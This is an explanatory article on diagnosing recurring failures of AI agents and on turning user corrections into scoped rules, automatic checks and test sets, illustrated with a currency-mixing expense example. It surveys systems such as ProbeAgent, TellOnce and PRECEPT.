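| Weak | At least three | Some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 (21.8%) |
| Task-specific | At least three | None | 48 (40.3%) |
| Unverified | Fewer than three | Any number | 25 (21.0%) |

Another 120 explanations had no siblings tested within the search budget. For about half of the 94 explanations with at least three tested siblings, the predicted error never recurred. A plausible account of one failure therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the agent will fail that way again. But the "task-specific" verdict doesn't prove the account wrong. The model may have identified the right step but the wrong trigger, or the error may be rare.

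### The arithmetic of the verdicts

The number of attempts per task has a large effect on the verdict. Suppose an agent makes the error in 30% of its attempts at any sibling task. With one attempt at each of three tasks, the chance that the error occurs in at least two of them is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%.

ProbeAgent normally makes three attempts per task and counts any recurrence. The chance that a task counts is then 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the chance of the verdict "agent behaviour" is

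3 × 0.657² × 0.343 + 0.657³ ≈ 0.728, or about 73%.

The agent is the same in both calculations. The next table extends them to other error rates, again with three sibling tasks.

| Error rate per attempt | "Agent behaviour", one attempt per task | "Agent behaviour", three attempts | "Task-specific", one attempt | "Task-specific", three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 18% | 73% | 39% |
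| 30% | 22% | 73% | 34% | 4% |
| 60% | 65% | 99% | 6% | Under 1% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to fail. In practice, some tasks are harder than others, so repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. For an agent with an average error rate of 30%, the real chance would then be between 22% and 73%. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts may well deserve a fix, but a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell it from one that occurs nearly every time. The error rate per attempt would be more informative.

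The rule also includes no comparison with tasks that lack the trigger. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work in 30% of attempts at tasks of every kind, and the proposed cause is spreadsheets. Testing three spreadsheet tasks would still produce the verdict "agent behaviour" about 73% of the time, even though spreadsheets did not contribute to the error.

### Removing only the trigger

A tester can make that comparison by pairing each task with a twin that differs only in the suspected trigger. For the expenses example, the twin might have a dinner of 40 dollars plus a 10% service charge and the same 60-dollar taxi. If the original supplies an exchange rate of 1.10 for its 40-euro dinner, both versions require the same calculation, 40 × 1.10 + 60 = 104, but only the original mixes units. If the assistant gets 12 of 20 originals wrong and 1 of 20 twins, the mixed units matter and the arithmetic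 is not the problem. If it gets both wrong equally often, the suspected trigger is wrong. A 44-dollar dinner would make a worse twin because it removes the multiplication along with the euros.

A clear result from such pairs would show when the error occurs, which may be enough for someone writing a rule, but it would not show what process inside the model causes it. The assistant might lose track of the units as it reads, or it might keep track of them and add the numbers anyway because most sums in its training data needed no conversion. Either process could produce the same mistakes on the same cases, so researchers would have to examine or alter the model's internal activity to tell which one is responsible.

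The cause may also lie outside the model. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in several harnesses, the software that manages an agent's context and tools and controls when it stops. Under one of them, Terminus 2, 46% of runs timed out, compared with 12% to 13% under three others. Of the six pairs among these four harnesses, one shared two groups of failures and another shared one. When the researchers counted only completed runs, the first pair shared one group and the second shared none, which suggests that some of the shared failures came from running out of time. An agent that runs out of time before saving its report will do so again on other long tasks, and it will look as if the agent forgets to save. Rerunning the tasks with a longer limit would test whether the time limit is the cause.

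### Judging whether two errors have the same cause

Counting how often an error recurs requires judging whether each new error is the same as the old one. In ProbeAgent, GPT-5.6 Sol makes this judgement. The same model also builds and reviews the tasks, explains the failures and describes what they have in common, so a misunderstanding at one stage may go unnoticed at the next.

The model also helps sort failures by cause. ProbeAgent first converts each explanation into an embedding and subtracts the average of all the embeddings, which removes much of what descriptions of agent failures have in common. In a check on 12 failures that people had sorted into three groups, the average similarity before this step was 0.704 within groups and 0.656 between groups. Subtracting the average widened the gap from 0.048 to 0.162. The check was tiny, but the narrow original gap is another reason to doubt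 the matching of the financial agent's failures, which relied on similarity alone.

ProbeAgent then links pairs of very similar failures automatically and sends doubtful pairs to the judge. It sets the cut-offs from a sample of pairs that the judge has labelled. Links alone can make groups far too broad, because A may resemble B and B resemble C even though A and C have little in common. In a run without a safeguard, 650 of 961 failures ended up in one group. To prevent this, ProbeAgent splits a group unless the average similarity among its members exceeds the similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. Finally, the model writes a description that must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it.

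Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and ProbeAgent sorted them into 565 groups. It produced descriptions that passed the final check for 536 of these groups. The descriptions are more specific than a label such as "incomplete work". One describes agents that plan a necessary call but never make it, and another describes agents that hand a customer over to a human and omit the required closing steps.

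However, most of these descriptions aren't established patterns. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure. Only 161 have any connection to a sibling test, and 33 have the verdict "agent behaviour". The number of groups also depends on the chosen margin, since raising the margin from 0.02 to 0.05 produces 659 groups from the same failures. How broad a group should be for retraining is a separate question.

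To check the descriptions, the researchers withheld a quarter of the failures and had the model assign them to groups. 88.5% of the assignments agreed with the model's own pairwise judgements. Since the same model made both decisions, the agreement mainly measures the model's consistency.

A human check provides better evidence for the descriptions, although the sample is small. Two annotators examined 30 failures, each paired once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. On average they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. But they didn't check the recurrence judge, which decides whether an agent has repeated an earlier error in a different task, so its accuracy is unknown.

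Model judges may be unreliable at spotting the kind of detail that often reveals a shared cause. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people sorting reasoning failures into types agreed closely (a kappa of 0.906, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but two passes by model judges over 600 outputs agreed on only 71.3%. The judges usually agreed on types with an obvious sign in the text, but never on cases where an early error had silently spread through the later reasoning.

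Model judges can also be too lenient. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three of them with human raters on only 24 explanations of software failures. The judges largely agreed with the raters on whether an explanation gave the cause, but all three were more likely than the raters to pass an explanation.

A judge's leniency matters more when one recurrence in three attempts is enough for a task to count. If the judge wrongly reports the old error in 10% of attempts, an error that never recurs will still be labelled "agent behaviour" about 18% of the time, by the same calculation as before. A tester can estimate the judge's false-alarm rate by giving it pairs of errors known to have different causes, such as a total that includes unconverted euros and a total that was added incorrectly.

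## Turning a correction into a rule with the right scope

"You added euros to dollars" describes one mistake in one total. The user didn't say how long the correction should last, which other sums it covers, or what the assistant should do when it has no exchange rate, so whoever turns it into a rule has to decide. The rule can be too narrow to help with the timesheet, or so broad that it blocks the purchase of notebooks.

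Zhou and colleagues ran a diagnostic and found that agents often break rules already in their context. They therefore built TellOnce to turn each correction automatically into a rule with a stated scope and, where it can, into a check that runs while the agent works. TellOnce uses a language model for this and leaves the agent's weights unchanged.

### From a complaint to a rule

Whoever writes the rule first has to decide whether the correction is meant to last. Zhou and colleagues contrast three messages to a coding agent. "Refactor this file" is an ordinary request. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a constraint that ends with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" sets a rule for the project, even if the user writes it only once.

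TellOnce first checks the message alone and, if unsure, treats it as a possible correction. It then reads the recent conversation to find out what the user was referring to. Any lasting rule must be supported by exact quotations from the user's message, and TellOnce stores no active rule if it can't determine the meaning or scope. The complaint about euros doesn't include the word "always", but there is good reason to keep it as a rule because the user was pointing out an error, not stating a wish for this trip. "Leave the taxi out this time" would apply only to the current task.

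The next step is to write down the condition that must be met. It helps to describe the correct result instead of the repair. If the repair was to convert euros to dollars, the condition could be that all amounts in a sum share one unit. Someone can check this in any sum, and the user can still ask for the total in euros.

The rule then needs a scope and exceptions. Here, it should cover addition, subtraction and comparison. If the assistant has no exchange rate, it should ask for one or give a subtotal for each currency. Some things that seem different can also be added as they are. For example, two adults and three children need five tickets, because both groups are counted in tickets.

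How far a rule can go beyond the user's words depends on the kind of correction. TellOnce stays close to those words. This suits preferences, because only the user knows whether a request for short answers also covers emails. For a factual error, the writer can widen the scope by reasoning about the cause. Hours and minutes, for example, need a common unit whether or not the user was thinking of timesheets. A system that requires a quotation from the user for everything would probably turn this complaint into a rule about currencies only.

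Finally, the new rule has to fit with the old ones. TellOnce can keep, revise, replace or split an existing rule, or add a new one. It attaches an exception to the rule the exception modifies, and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. For example, a stored preference for concise answers changes if the user says "from now on, be more detailed", but not if they say "be detailed this time".

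Suppose the expenses assistant already has a rule to list every receipt in its original currency. That rule is compatible with the new one about conversion if the old rule applies to the list and the new one applies to the total. The writer should record which rule applies where, or the assistant may take the old rule as a reason not to convert. An earlier note to "always convert euros to dollars" is now redundant, and it would be wrong for a user who wants totals in euros.

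Zhou and colleagues tested some of these decisions separately. They phrased each of 24 behaviours in eight ways, producing 192 instructions, some lasting, some temporary and some unclear about when they applied. TellOnce rejected all 48 temporary instructions, deferred all 24 unclear ones and admitted 113 of the 120 lasting ones. Two judges agreed that it had preserved the behaviour, scope and trigger in 105 of the 120, so it lost or distorted about one lasting correction in eight.

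Real complaints are probably harder to turn into rules than the test phrasings, which were designed to show whether an instruction should last and where it applied. A complaint like "you added euros to dollars" shows neither. In 16 updates drawn from real correction logs, TellOnce made the right kind of change in 15, but it also picked the right existing rule to change in only 13 of those.

### Turning the rule into a check

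Once a rule is written, TellOnce's compiler, the component that prepares checks, assigns it one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Kind of rule | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Check by program | Simple, applies everywhere, no conditions or exceptions | Code tests the agent's work directly |
| Check by language model | Clear, but needs interpretation | A model judges the work against written criteria |
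| Guidance only | Clear, but no check passes validation | The agent reads the rule, and nothing enforces it |
| Inactive | Ambiguous | The agent doesn't see the rule |

The programmatic checks cover only required fields in a structured reply, word limits, and fields that must have an exact value. The rule about units has conditions, so a language model would have to check it. A developer whose expense software stores every amount with its currency could do better by writing a few lines of code that compare the currencies before each addition and stop if they differ.

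A check needs testing before anyone relies on it. For the units rule, the test cases might look like this:

| Case | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| 40 euros become 44 dollars, and the total with the taxi is 104 dollars | Satisfied |
| 3 hours plus 45 minutes gives 48 | Violated |
| 12 notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 48 dollars | Not applicable |
| "The trip cost 104 dollars", with no receipts to compare | Unknown |

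TellOnce generates three to nine cases for each check, including at least one that complies with the rule, one that violates it and one where it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and if any label differs from the expected answer, the check goes back for revision. TellOnce then runs the check on every case and activates it only if all the verdicts are right. After three failed revisions, the rule becomes guidance or stays inactive. Once active, a check can return "unknown" when evidence is missing, which doesn't count as compliance but doesn't block the agent.

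This procedure tests whether the check matches the rule, not whether the rule has the right scope. If the rule mentions only currencies, the compiler and the reviewer will both label a timesheet "not applicable", and the check will pass even if the rule should cover timesheets too. Cases that expose a scope error have to come from elsewhere, such as later failures or a person who knows the subject.

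Many rules never get a check. Zhou and colleagues gave the compiler 31 correctly written rules, and it rightly built no checks for 19 that nobody could judge from the available evidence. For the other 12, it produced eight checks that passed validation. In a separate test, the model-based checker got three of 48 judgements wrong.

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that derives its checks from a different record of corrections, the edits developers make to their prompts. These developers send one prompt to a language model many times with different data, and when the output is bad, they usually add an instruction to the prompt. In the paper's main example, a film-streaming service generates a note on why a user should watch a film, and the developer later adds that the note must not mention the user's race. The edit shows what the developer wants to prevent,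 and because the model may still not follow the instruction, it is also a good candidate for an automatic check on the output.

SPADE had GPT-4 turn each edit into criteria, and the criteria into checks written as short Python functions. A handful of edits often produced more than 50 checks, many of them redundant or vague. SPADE then used outputs the developer had labelled good or bad to choose a small set of checks that caught most of the bad outputs and rarely flagged the good ones. On nine pipelines with about 75 examples each, this method selected 14% fewer checks and caused 21% fewer false alarms than simpler methods.

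With so few examples, some failures won't appear. For example, a check on a 200-word limit looks useless if every labelled output is short. SPADE therefore also keeps a check when no other selected check covers the same failure. LangChain, a company that makes tools for such pipelines, released the part of SPADE that proposes checks, and developers used it for more than 2,000 pipelines. This usage is evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how many errors the checks caught.

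Shankar and colleagues could largely leave out scope, because an instruction in a prompt applies to the pipeline that uses that prompt. Users correct a general assistant during many kinds of work, so TellOnce has to work out where each correction applies.

### Results on later tasks

To test the whole system, Zhou and colleagues had three simulated users correct the agents during a set of learning tasks. Each user had a hidden profile of preferences, with conditions and exceptions. The researchers then froze the learned rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent violated at least one preference. PGMem, a memory system, was the strongest competitor.

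| Tasks | Model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

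Compared with the baseline rate for the agent without memory, the retention gain ranges from 23 points (Haiku, travel planning) to 65 points (Luna, ClawArena). The agents solved about as many tasks as before, and their scores were within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's.

In travel planning, the written rules accounted for nearly all of the reduction in violations, and the checks lowered the violation rate by at most another 2.7 points. The checks mattered much more on ClawArena, where Luna's violation rate was about 15 points lower with the full system than with the relevant rules as plain text. Most of this reduction came before the final repair, when TellOnce inspects the finished answer and asks for changes, so it was probably due to checks and feedback earlier in the task.

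The improvement is large, but the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, learned the rules, ran the checks and scored the final violations. The scorer had no access to the rules or the results of the checks. Still, an agent that revises its work until it passes GPT-6 Luna's checks has a good chance of scoring well with GPT-6 Luna, including where a person would disagree with the model's judgment.

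The simulated users also only roughly approximate real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared them with the correction histories of five AI researchers. The simulated users objected at 95% of the moments when the researchers had, but their feedback recovered the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. A system that learns well from simulated complaints may therefore learn less from real ones.

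The results also concern preferences, which an agent can hardly guess but can often follow once it knows them. Mistakes in reasoning may be harder to correct. The closest test of this used SWE-Together, a set of programming tasks on which a simulated user pointed out problems in the agent's solutions. After 60 of these tasks, the agents attempted 49 new ones. Before any feedback on the new task, TellOnce raised the average quality score very slightly, by 1.8 points to 38.2 for Luna and by 1.6 points to 38.6 for Sol.

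Selecting the relevant rules can become harder as the collection grows. With 47 rules, TellOnce selected 93% of those relevant to a task, and 85% of its selections were relevant. With 497 rules, these fell to 80% and 70%. A practical reason to write general rules is that they keep the collection smaller. For example, one rule about units can replace separate rules for currencies, hours and weights.

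### How general the wording should be

Guo and colleagues' experiment on recurring security weaknesses showed that agents carry over little from a repair. They also tested how specific a rule needs to be by giving the agents six kinds of guidance on the later tasks, without any earlier repair. Most of the principles came from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security advice. The shortened examples here are for a task that stores users' data in a cache.

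| Guidance | Example | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
| A general reminder | Follow good security practice | 25.3% |
| All 218 published principles | Validate data length (one of the 218) | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant published principles | Validate data length, check ranges, shorten long inputs | 23.3% |
| A principle restated for the class of code | When adding a caller's data to a shared, lasting store, limit the number and size of entries, and still accept data within the limits | 16.7% |
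| Guidance written for the task | Store the data only if this cache and this record are below a maximum size | 6.9% |
| A description of the reference solution | The same, with limits of 10,000 entries and 1,000 items | 8.1% |

Only the last three produced a gain that Guo and colleagues could distinguish from zero. A model rated the published principles as directly addressing the weakness in 19 of the 27 later tasks, so missing knowledge explains few of the failures. "Validate data length" is correct, but the agent still has to realise that length matters in a cache of user records, whereas the restated principle describes that place.

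The same problem could affect the rule about units. "Amounts in a sum share one unit" may be true and well scoped but still have no effect, because nothing in it prompts the assistant at the right moment. On this evidence, a better wording would be "Before adding quantities, check the unit of each one, and convert them to the same unit if they differ." The invariant is still useful as the standard for judging the answer.

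Guidance written for the task worked best, but only someone who already knows the task's flaw can write it. A person who knows that the dinner price is in euros could just convert it. The restated principle is the most specific wording that can still help with a task nobody has looked at.

### Revising rules on fresh runs

The researchers wrote the restated principles by hand. Guo and colleagues then built PRECEPT, a system that writes and revises them automatically. It starts from the published principles and adds to each one, as needed, a situation where it applies, a check that must hold there, and behaviour that must remain allowed.

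PRECEPT runs the agent on 507 training tasks and sorts its failures by what went wrong with the guidance. Each kind of failure calls for a different change. If no principle covered the situation, a new one is needed. If the agent didn't open the document that contained the principle, the index needs a better entry. If the agent applied a principle but its check missed the flaw, the check needs to be more precise. If the principle was so strict that the code rejected valid input, it needs an explicit exception.

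A model then drafts the change for a whole class of code. It has instructions not to use names or details from the training tasks, but it often does. Across the three main runs, an automatic check flagged 147 of 338 drafts (43%), most often for repeating a task's own names. The agents' notes had the same fault, so a person or an automated check needs to inspect drafts from a model like this for details from the original case.

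To decide whether to keep a draft, PRECEPT runs the agent again with both the old library of principles and the new one. Reusing the earlier runs would be misleading because PRECEPT chose the target tasks from the agent's failures. Those failures were partly bad luck, so the agent would do better on a second attempt even if the new principle were worthless. Guo and colleagues measured this bias with an earlier version of their acceptance test, which accepted 68% of ineffective revisions when it reused the runs that had prompted them and 12% when it used fresh runs.

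A revision must also do no harm elsewhere. PRECEPT estimates its effect on all the training tasks as

overall effect = w × effect on the target tasks + (1 − w) × effect on the other tasks,

where w is the share of tasks that the revision targets. If a revision raises the success rate by 50 points on 10 of the 507 tasks, it adds about 1 point overall, and a loss of 1 point on the other 497 would cancel it. PRECEPT also rejects a revision if the agent clearly produces less working code than it did with no library at all, allowing for a tolerance of 3 points. The comparison is always with the original agent, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

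PRECEPT took three rounds to accept one revision. Following an earlier principle, the agent put a space between pieces of web-page text, even inside lists, where the tests expected no space. PRECEPT drafted an exception for lists but tested it together with other changes, one of them harmful. The agent produced less working code with the whole package, so PRECEPT rejected the exception. In a second round, the exception raised success by about 50 points on its target tasks but made too little difference overall. After a third round, PRECEPT had enough evidence to keep it.

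On types of task that PRECEPT had not used for training, the agents improved considerably:

| Agent | Working code that is secure: before | After | All runs with working code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3% | 98.5% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 97.1% | 46.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen Code | 81.9% | 97.8% | 45.0% | 48.9% |

On average, then, the added security did not reduce how much of the code worked. In the recurrence experiment, the agents repeated the original type of weakness in 11.5% of runs when given the library for the later task, compared with 15.0% when they had written their own notes and 27.5% at baseline. The library's advantage over the notes was only 3.5 points, even though the notes had helped mainly with variants of the repaired task.

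Selecting revisions carefully seems to matter, but the evidence for that is thinner. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RuleEvolve, which also changes and prunes rules repeatedly, but to produce shorter code at lower cost. Guo and colleagues rebuilt RuleEvolve, since its code isn't public, and gave it their security objective. With its rules, 83% to 84% of the agents' working code was secure, about the same as with the published principles. They also ran a short version of PRECEPT that kept every revision it could apply. It kept 19 revisions instead of 7, and the secure share was 90.0% instead of 96.4%, but this compares single runs.

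This method requires far more resources than a user with one complaint has. Each main run executed the agent between 35,600 and 46,400 times. With the finished library, the agent also reads about twice as much text per task.

The method failed in existing software projects. Without guidance, 13.5% of Codex's working code was secure, compared with 13.0% when it had guidance from a library developed on such projects. Avoiding about half of the 30 failures that Guo and colleagues examined required knowing how the particular project enforces security. In Jinja, a program for generating web pages, Codex followed the general principle and neutralised dangerous characters in attribute values, but the vulnerability came from a space in an attribute's name. General rules were of little use because the errors had so little in common. Of the security problems that PRECEPT identified in these projects,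 98% each occurred in only one task, compared with 70% in the experiments with single functions.

### Rules that reach too far

A rule that is too broad can look like a success because the original error stops. For example, code that rejects every input has no exploitable weakness. In a preliminary run, Guo and colleagues started with principles written by a model instead of published ones. The agents did worse than with no guidance because the principles led them to reject valid input.

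PRECEPT's finished library for Codex contains a clear case of a principle that was too broad. PRECEPT had derived it from tasks about leaking sensitive information. It said that the agent should fill in a template's placeholders with a standard Python function, `str.format`, and it applied to any "template string with placeholders". That included web-page templates that mark placeholders with double braces. `str.format` treats double braces as ordinary text, so a greeting to Alice came out with stray braces around her name.

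On the ten test tasks with such templates, Codex produced working code in 69% of runs without guidance but only 46% with the library. The code failed its functional tests in 72% of runs in which Codex had opened the principle, compared with 33% of the others. This drop did not affect the share of working code that was secure, which stayed at 100%.

The average did not reveal the problem either. Codex produced working code in 51.4% of all test runs, compared with 51.3% before, because gains on other weaknesses made up for the loss. The rule would also have passed under PRECEPT's 3-point tolerance. Tasks of this type made up 21 of the 507 training tasks, so even a 23-point loss on them would lower the total by about 1 point (23 × 21 ÷ 507). To catch such a rule, the tester has to report each kind of task separately or include near misses.

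Some limits on a rule's scope are easy to overlook because every training example shares them. All of PRECEPT's main training tasks were in Python. When Guo and colleagues tried the library on a benchmark in five languages, it helped with Python, but the agent produced much less working code in C, C++ and JavaScript. The published principles also reduced working code on this benchmark, so the Python lessons can't have caused all of the drop.

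TellOnce includes some protection against overly broad rules. The agent's instructions give the user's current request precedence over anything learned earlier. The agent can also appeal a check once per answer by supplying evidence, and a separate model call reviews the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, that answer goes through, but the stored rule doesn't change, so it could block the next invoice too until someone narrows its scope.

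### When one rule is worth more than many patches

Writing a general rule takes more effort than patching one case and is more likely to fail. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate when a general rule is worth the effort.

Suppose a system fails in M different scenarios. In each round, one of the M comes up at random. If it still causes an error, the developer tries to fix it and succeeds with probability p_R. When s scenarios remain unfixed, the chance of removing one in the next round is (s/M) × p_R, so the expected wait is M/(s × p_R) rounds. Adding the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives the expected number of rounds until everything is fixed:

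E[T_R] = (M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Now suppose the scenarios fall into K equal groups, each with one cause, and the developer tries to fix the whole group at once, with a smaller chance of success, p_P. The same reasoning gives

E[T_P] = (K / p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

If 1,000 scenarios fall into 100 groups, and a fix has a 50% chance of working for a single case and a 10% chance for a group, patching single cases takes about 15,000 rounds and fixing groups takes about 5,200. Fixing groups is faster even though nine in ten attempts fail. The two methods would take equally long if a group fix had about a 3.5% chance of working.

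The difference comes largely from waiting for the last few scenarios to turn up. The patching developer spends about 5,900 of the 15,000 rounds on the final ten. Fixing only 90% of the scenarios takes about 4,600 rounds with patches and 2,300 with group fixes. In practice, the scenarios that turn up last are usually the rare ones, which matter a great deal for a car and perhaps very little for an expenses assistant.

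The formula for group fixes depends on assumptions that often fail. The figures below come from applying the formula, or the reasoning behind it, to some less favourable cases with the same 1,000 scenarios.

| Situation | Expected rounds |
|---|---|
| Patching case by case | 15,000 |
| 100 equal groups, correctly identified | 5,200 |
| The same, but the developer identifies the right group only half the time | 10,400 |
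| One group of 901 and 99 scenarios with causes of their own | 51,800 |
| The same, but the developer patches the 99 individually | 10,400 |
| No shared causes, but the developer attempts general fixes anyway | 74,900 |

The general approach does worst when the groups are unequal in size. A developer who attempts a difficult general fix for each of the 99 isolated scenarios wastes most of the effort, and would do better to keep general fixes for errors that share a cause with others. The last row also contradicts Chang and colleagues' claim that, with a poor grouping, the general approach at worst comes to resemble patching. By their formula, it takes five times as long as patching if general fixes are five times less likely to succeed.

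Developers also don't know the groups in advance. A wrong diagnosis leads to a fix for the wrong group, which lowers the overall chance of success. In this example, the diagnosis has to be right about 35% of the time for general fixes to break even. When Huang and colleagues tested explanations of agent failures on new tasks, about half of the explanations with enough tests never predicted a recurrence. This suggests that the margin above 35% could be thin, although it isn't a rate of wrong diagnoses.

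The model also assumes that a fixed scenario stays fixed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that forgetting affects both approaches equally, but there is no reason why it should. A broad rule can break many cases at once, as the template rule did. But the developer needs only 100 successful group fixes, compared with 1,000 patches, so the average group fix would have to break more than ten times as much as the average patch to do more harm in total.

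Attempting a general fix may also take more work than attempting a patch. PRECEPT's tens of thousands of runs are an extreme case. In the example, the developer needs about 1,000 attempts to fix all the groups and about 2,000 to patch every scenario, so general fixes still take less work overall if each attempt takes less than twice as much work as an attempted patch.

Chang and colleagues accept that patching may be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, when they have little in common, or when a general fix is far harder than a patch. They also allow for quick patches in urgent cases. A user who files expenses for one trip to Paris a year can manage with a note about euros. A company whose assistant also adds up timesheets, fuel and stock has a much better reason to write the rule about units, and could still use the note while it tests the rule.

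## Building tests that change the case and keep the cause

A company that has written a rule about units should test it on new cases in which an assistant without the rule could make the same error, and on a few in which the rule should make no difference. Rerunning the dinner and the taxi would show little, since the rule's author had them in mind, and an ordinary collection of expense questions may contain hardly any sums with mixed units.

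### A test set for the units rule

The tester starts from the invariant, "Amounts in a sum share one unit", and lists what can change without affecting whether it applies. Here that includes the names, the numbers, the wording of the request, the format (a sentence, a receipt or a spreadsheet), the subject, and the tools the assistant uses to get its figures. Every variant has to keep three things:

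- the amounts to be added or compared are in different units;
- nothing in the task converts them or tells the assistant to do so;
- using the numbers as they stand gives a different answer from the right one.

The last condition is easy to overlook. For example, if the user wants the total to the nearest hundred dollars, 104 rounds to 100, and nobody can tell from the answer whether the assistant converted the euros.

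The tester then writes cases that differ more and more from the original. In the cases most like the original, it's best to change one or two things at a time, so that the tester can trace a failure to the change that caused it. In the set below, a euro is worth 1.10 dollars and a pound is worth 1.30, and the assistant has both rates.

| | Case | Kind | Right answer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
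| 1 | Dinner for 40 euros, taxi for 60 dollars | Exact repeat | 104 dollars | 100 dollars |
| 2 | Museum for 20 pounds, lunch for 15 dollars | Near variant | 41 dollars | 35 dollars |
| 3 | A spreadsheet with 25 and 40 in one column, EUR and USD in the next | Near variant | 67.50 dollars | 65 dollars |
| 4 | 40 Swiss francs and 60 dollars, with no exchange rate to be had | Near variant | A request for the rate, or two subtotals | 100 dollars |
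| 5 | 3 hours and 45 minutes on a timesheet | Far variant | 3.75 hours | 48 |
| 6 | Which cable is longer, 150 centimetres or 2 metres? | Far variant | The 2-metre cable | The 150-centimetre cable |
| 7 | A stock database lists 3 boxes of 12 pens and 5 loose pens. How many pens? | Far variant | 41 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 notebooks at 4 dollars each | Near miss | 48 dollars | An objection to the units |
| 9 | Dinner for 40 euros, museum for 25 euros, total wanted in euros | Near miss | 65 euros | 71.50 dollars |
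| 10 | Tickets for 2 adults and 3 children | Near miss | 5 tickets | A refusal to add them |

Each near miss tests for a different way the fix could be too broad. The notebooks would expose a rule against ever combining units, the two euro amounts would expose a rule that converts all euros to dollars, and the tickets would expose a rule that treats any two labels as different units.

A good near miss is as close as possible to a case where the rule applies. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such pairs of cases to repair security flaws. Starting from an input that crashes a program, a language model makes small changes until it has one version that still causes the crash and another that doesn't. In one program, a call with 63 arguments ran past the end of the memory set aside for it, while a call with 62 fitted. A good patch has to prevent the overflow without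 affecting the call with 62 arguments.

Liu and colleagues also require both inputs to reach the same part of the code. An input that the program immediately rejects as malformed doesn't crash it either, but it doesn't show where the boundary is. Similarly, a request to translate a menu would be a poor near miss for the units rule, because the assistant would have no chance to misapply the rule.

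Before the set is used, someone who didn't write it should solve each case without seeing the answer. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson did this in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, which used 60 templates for short programming questions. They had two experienced programmers each solve one question from every template, then compared the solutions with the automatic answer checks. As a result, they reworded 10 questions and corrected 10 checks. Without this step, they would have counted some correct answers as errors.

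The tester also has to hide most of the cases from whoever writes the rule until the rule is final. That person can see the original and perhaps one near variant. If they then revise the rule because it failed on the cables, the cable question no longer tests whether the rule generalises. The tester will need a replacement, so it helps to prepare several versions of each row in advance. Ten cases are also too few to estimate an error rate, so each row is more useful as a template for twenty cases.

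### Templates with new values

The simplest method is a template, which keeps the wording and task fixed and changes the values. Row 2 could become "[item] for [amount] pounds, [item] for [amount] dollars", and a few lines of code could fill it in and calculate the right answers. Because so little changes, the variants should be about equally difficult, which makes an isolated failure informative.

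Honarvar and colleagues used this to look for gaps in what language models can do. One template asks for a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, and the two positions vary. The researchers made 100 versions of each of 60 templates, for a total of 6,000 questions. They asked 22 models each question five times at each of two settings for the randomness of the output, and collected 1.32 million answers. They marked the answers using fixed tests and by comparing each program with a reference solution on random inputs.

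The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave correct answers more than 95% of the time on the median template, but each did far worse on 9 to 14 of the 60 templates. Across all the models, there were many templates where a model could write the function for some positions but not for others. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably fail in fewer cases.

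Asking every question five times helps to distinguish gaps in ability from bad luck. A model that gets a question right in two of five attempts can solve the problem, but unreliably. If it fails all five but solves most of the neighbouring questions, the particular values probably matter. Honarvar and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons would be unlikely to solve the problem for most positions yet fail for 100 and 200.

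That inference needs some care because changing the values can change how hard a question is. The researchers deliberately included odd cases, such as asking for all elements between positions 0 and 1 when neither position counts. The right answer is an empty list, but a model that handles ordinary ranges well could still get this wrong because the request is unusual. For the units rule, using 39.87 euros instead of 40 makes arithmetic slips more likely.

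Templates also cover only the variations their writers think of. A thousand versions of row 2 will still be about pounds and dollars, so a note about currencies could pass them all.

### Relations that need no answer key

For some tasks, it is hard to calculate the right answer to every variant. The tester can use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the answer must change when the question changes in a known way. The assistant answers both versions, and the tester compares the two answers with each other instead of with an answer key.

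All four relations below hold for a correct expense total, but only two of them fail when an assistant adds 40 euros and 60 dollars to get 100.

| Change to the question | Effect on a correct total | Faulty assistant's totals | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the receipts in another order | None | 100, then 100 | No |
| Double every amount | Doubles | 100, then 200 | No |
| Give the dinner as 44 dollars, not 40 euros | None | 100, then 104 | Yes |
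| Raise the exchange rate from 1.10 to 1.20 | Rises by 4 dollars | 100, then 100 | Yes |

A useful relation changes something the missing step would have handled, here the units or the rate. Even then, passing shows only that the answers are consistent. An assistant that always answered "0 dollars" would satisfy the first three relations, so the set also needs some cases with known answers.

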